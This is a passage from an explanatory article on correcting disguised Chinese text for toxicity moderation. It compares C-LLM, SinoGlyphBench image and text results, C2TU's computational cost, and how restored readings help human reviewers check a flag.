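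To fix this, Li and colleagues removed the multi-character Chinese words from the vocabulary of Qwen1.5 (2024), so that every Chinese character became a separate token. At first, this raised the 7-billion-parameter version's perplexity, a measure on which lower is better, from 24.5 to 431.7. Further training on about 2 billion tokens brought it down to 31.2, still about a quarter higher than before. After training on correction pairs, the resulting model, C-LLM, outperformed existing correctors by an average of 10% on two benchmarks. They tested it on typos, not on disguised insults.

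SinoGlyphBench partly tests this explanation, because Wang and colleagues also gave ten of the models the texts as images, which bypass the text tokens. For texts altered throughout with lookalikes, these models kept 74.1% of their correct decisions with images, while all twelve models kept 66.7% with text. This would be expected if カ and 力 look alike in a picture but have unrelated tokens. For split characters, however, images did worse, at 70.2% against 77.8%. Tokens are therefore at most part of the problem, and models also make errors when reading images.

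### Cost and what a reviewer can see

Asking a large model to restore and judge every post takes a lot of computation because the model has to write so much. The SinoGlyphBench format requires two copies of the post, a summary and a label, so a 40-character post needs well over 80 characters of output. C2TU only scores sentences. Ma and colleagues estimate that its computation grows with the square of the text's length times the square of the number of candidate words, while that of generating text grows with the cube of the length. On that estimate, C2TU would need less computation for a 40-character post with up to six candidates. The estimate overstates the work of generating text, since most systems store earlier calculations instead of repeating them for each new character.

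A site could limit the expense by running a small corrector on every post and sending only the doubtful ones to a large model. None of these studies measures the cost or accuracy of that arrangement.

Restored text also helps the people who review moderation decisions. Ma and colleagues point out that most toxicity detectors return only a yes or a no. A reviewer who sees only "toxic" next to 这大厦避风了 has little basis for checking the decision, but one who also sees the proposed reading can quickly accept or reject it.

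A large language model can also restore the text, but its verdict may not depend on the restored version. GPT-4o-mini reached correct verdicts from wrong readings, so a reviewer would learn little from its restored text alone about why it flagged a post. A separate corrector passes only the corrected text to the classifier, so the reviewer can see exactly what the classifier judged. The reviewer also needs the original, because the corrector may have introduced the insult.
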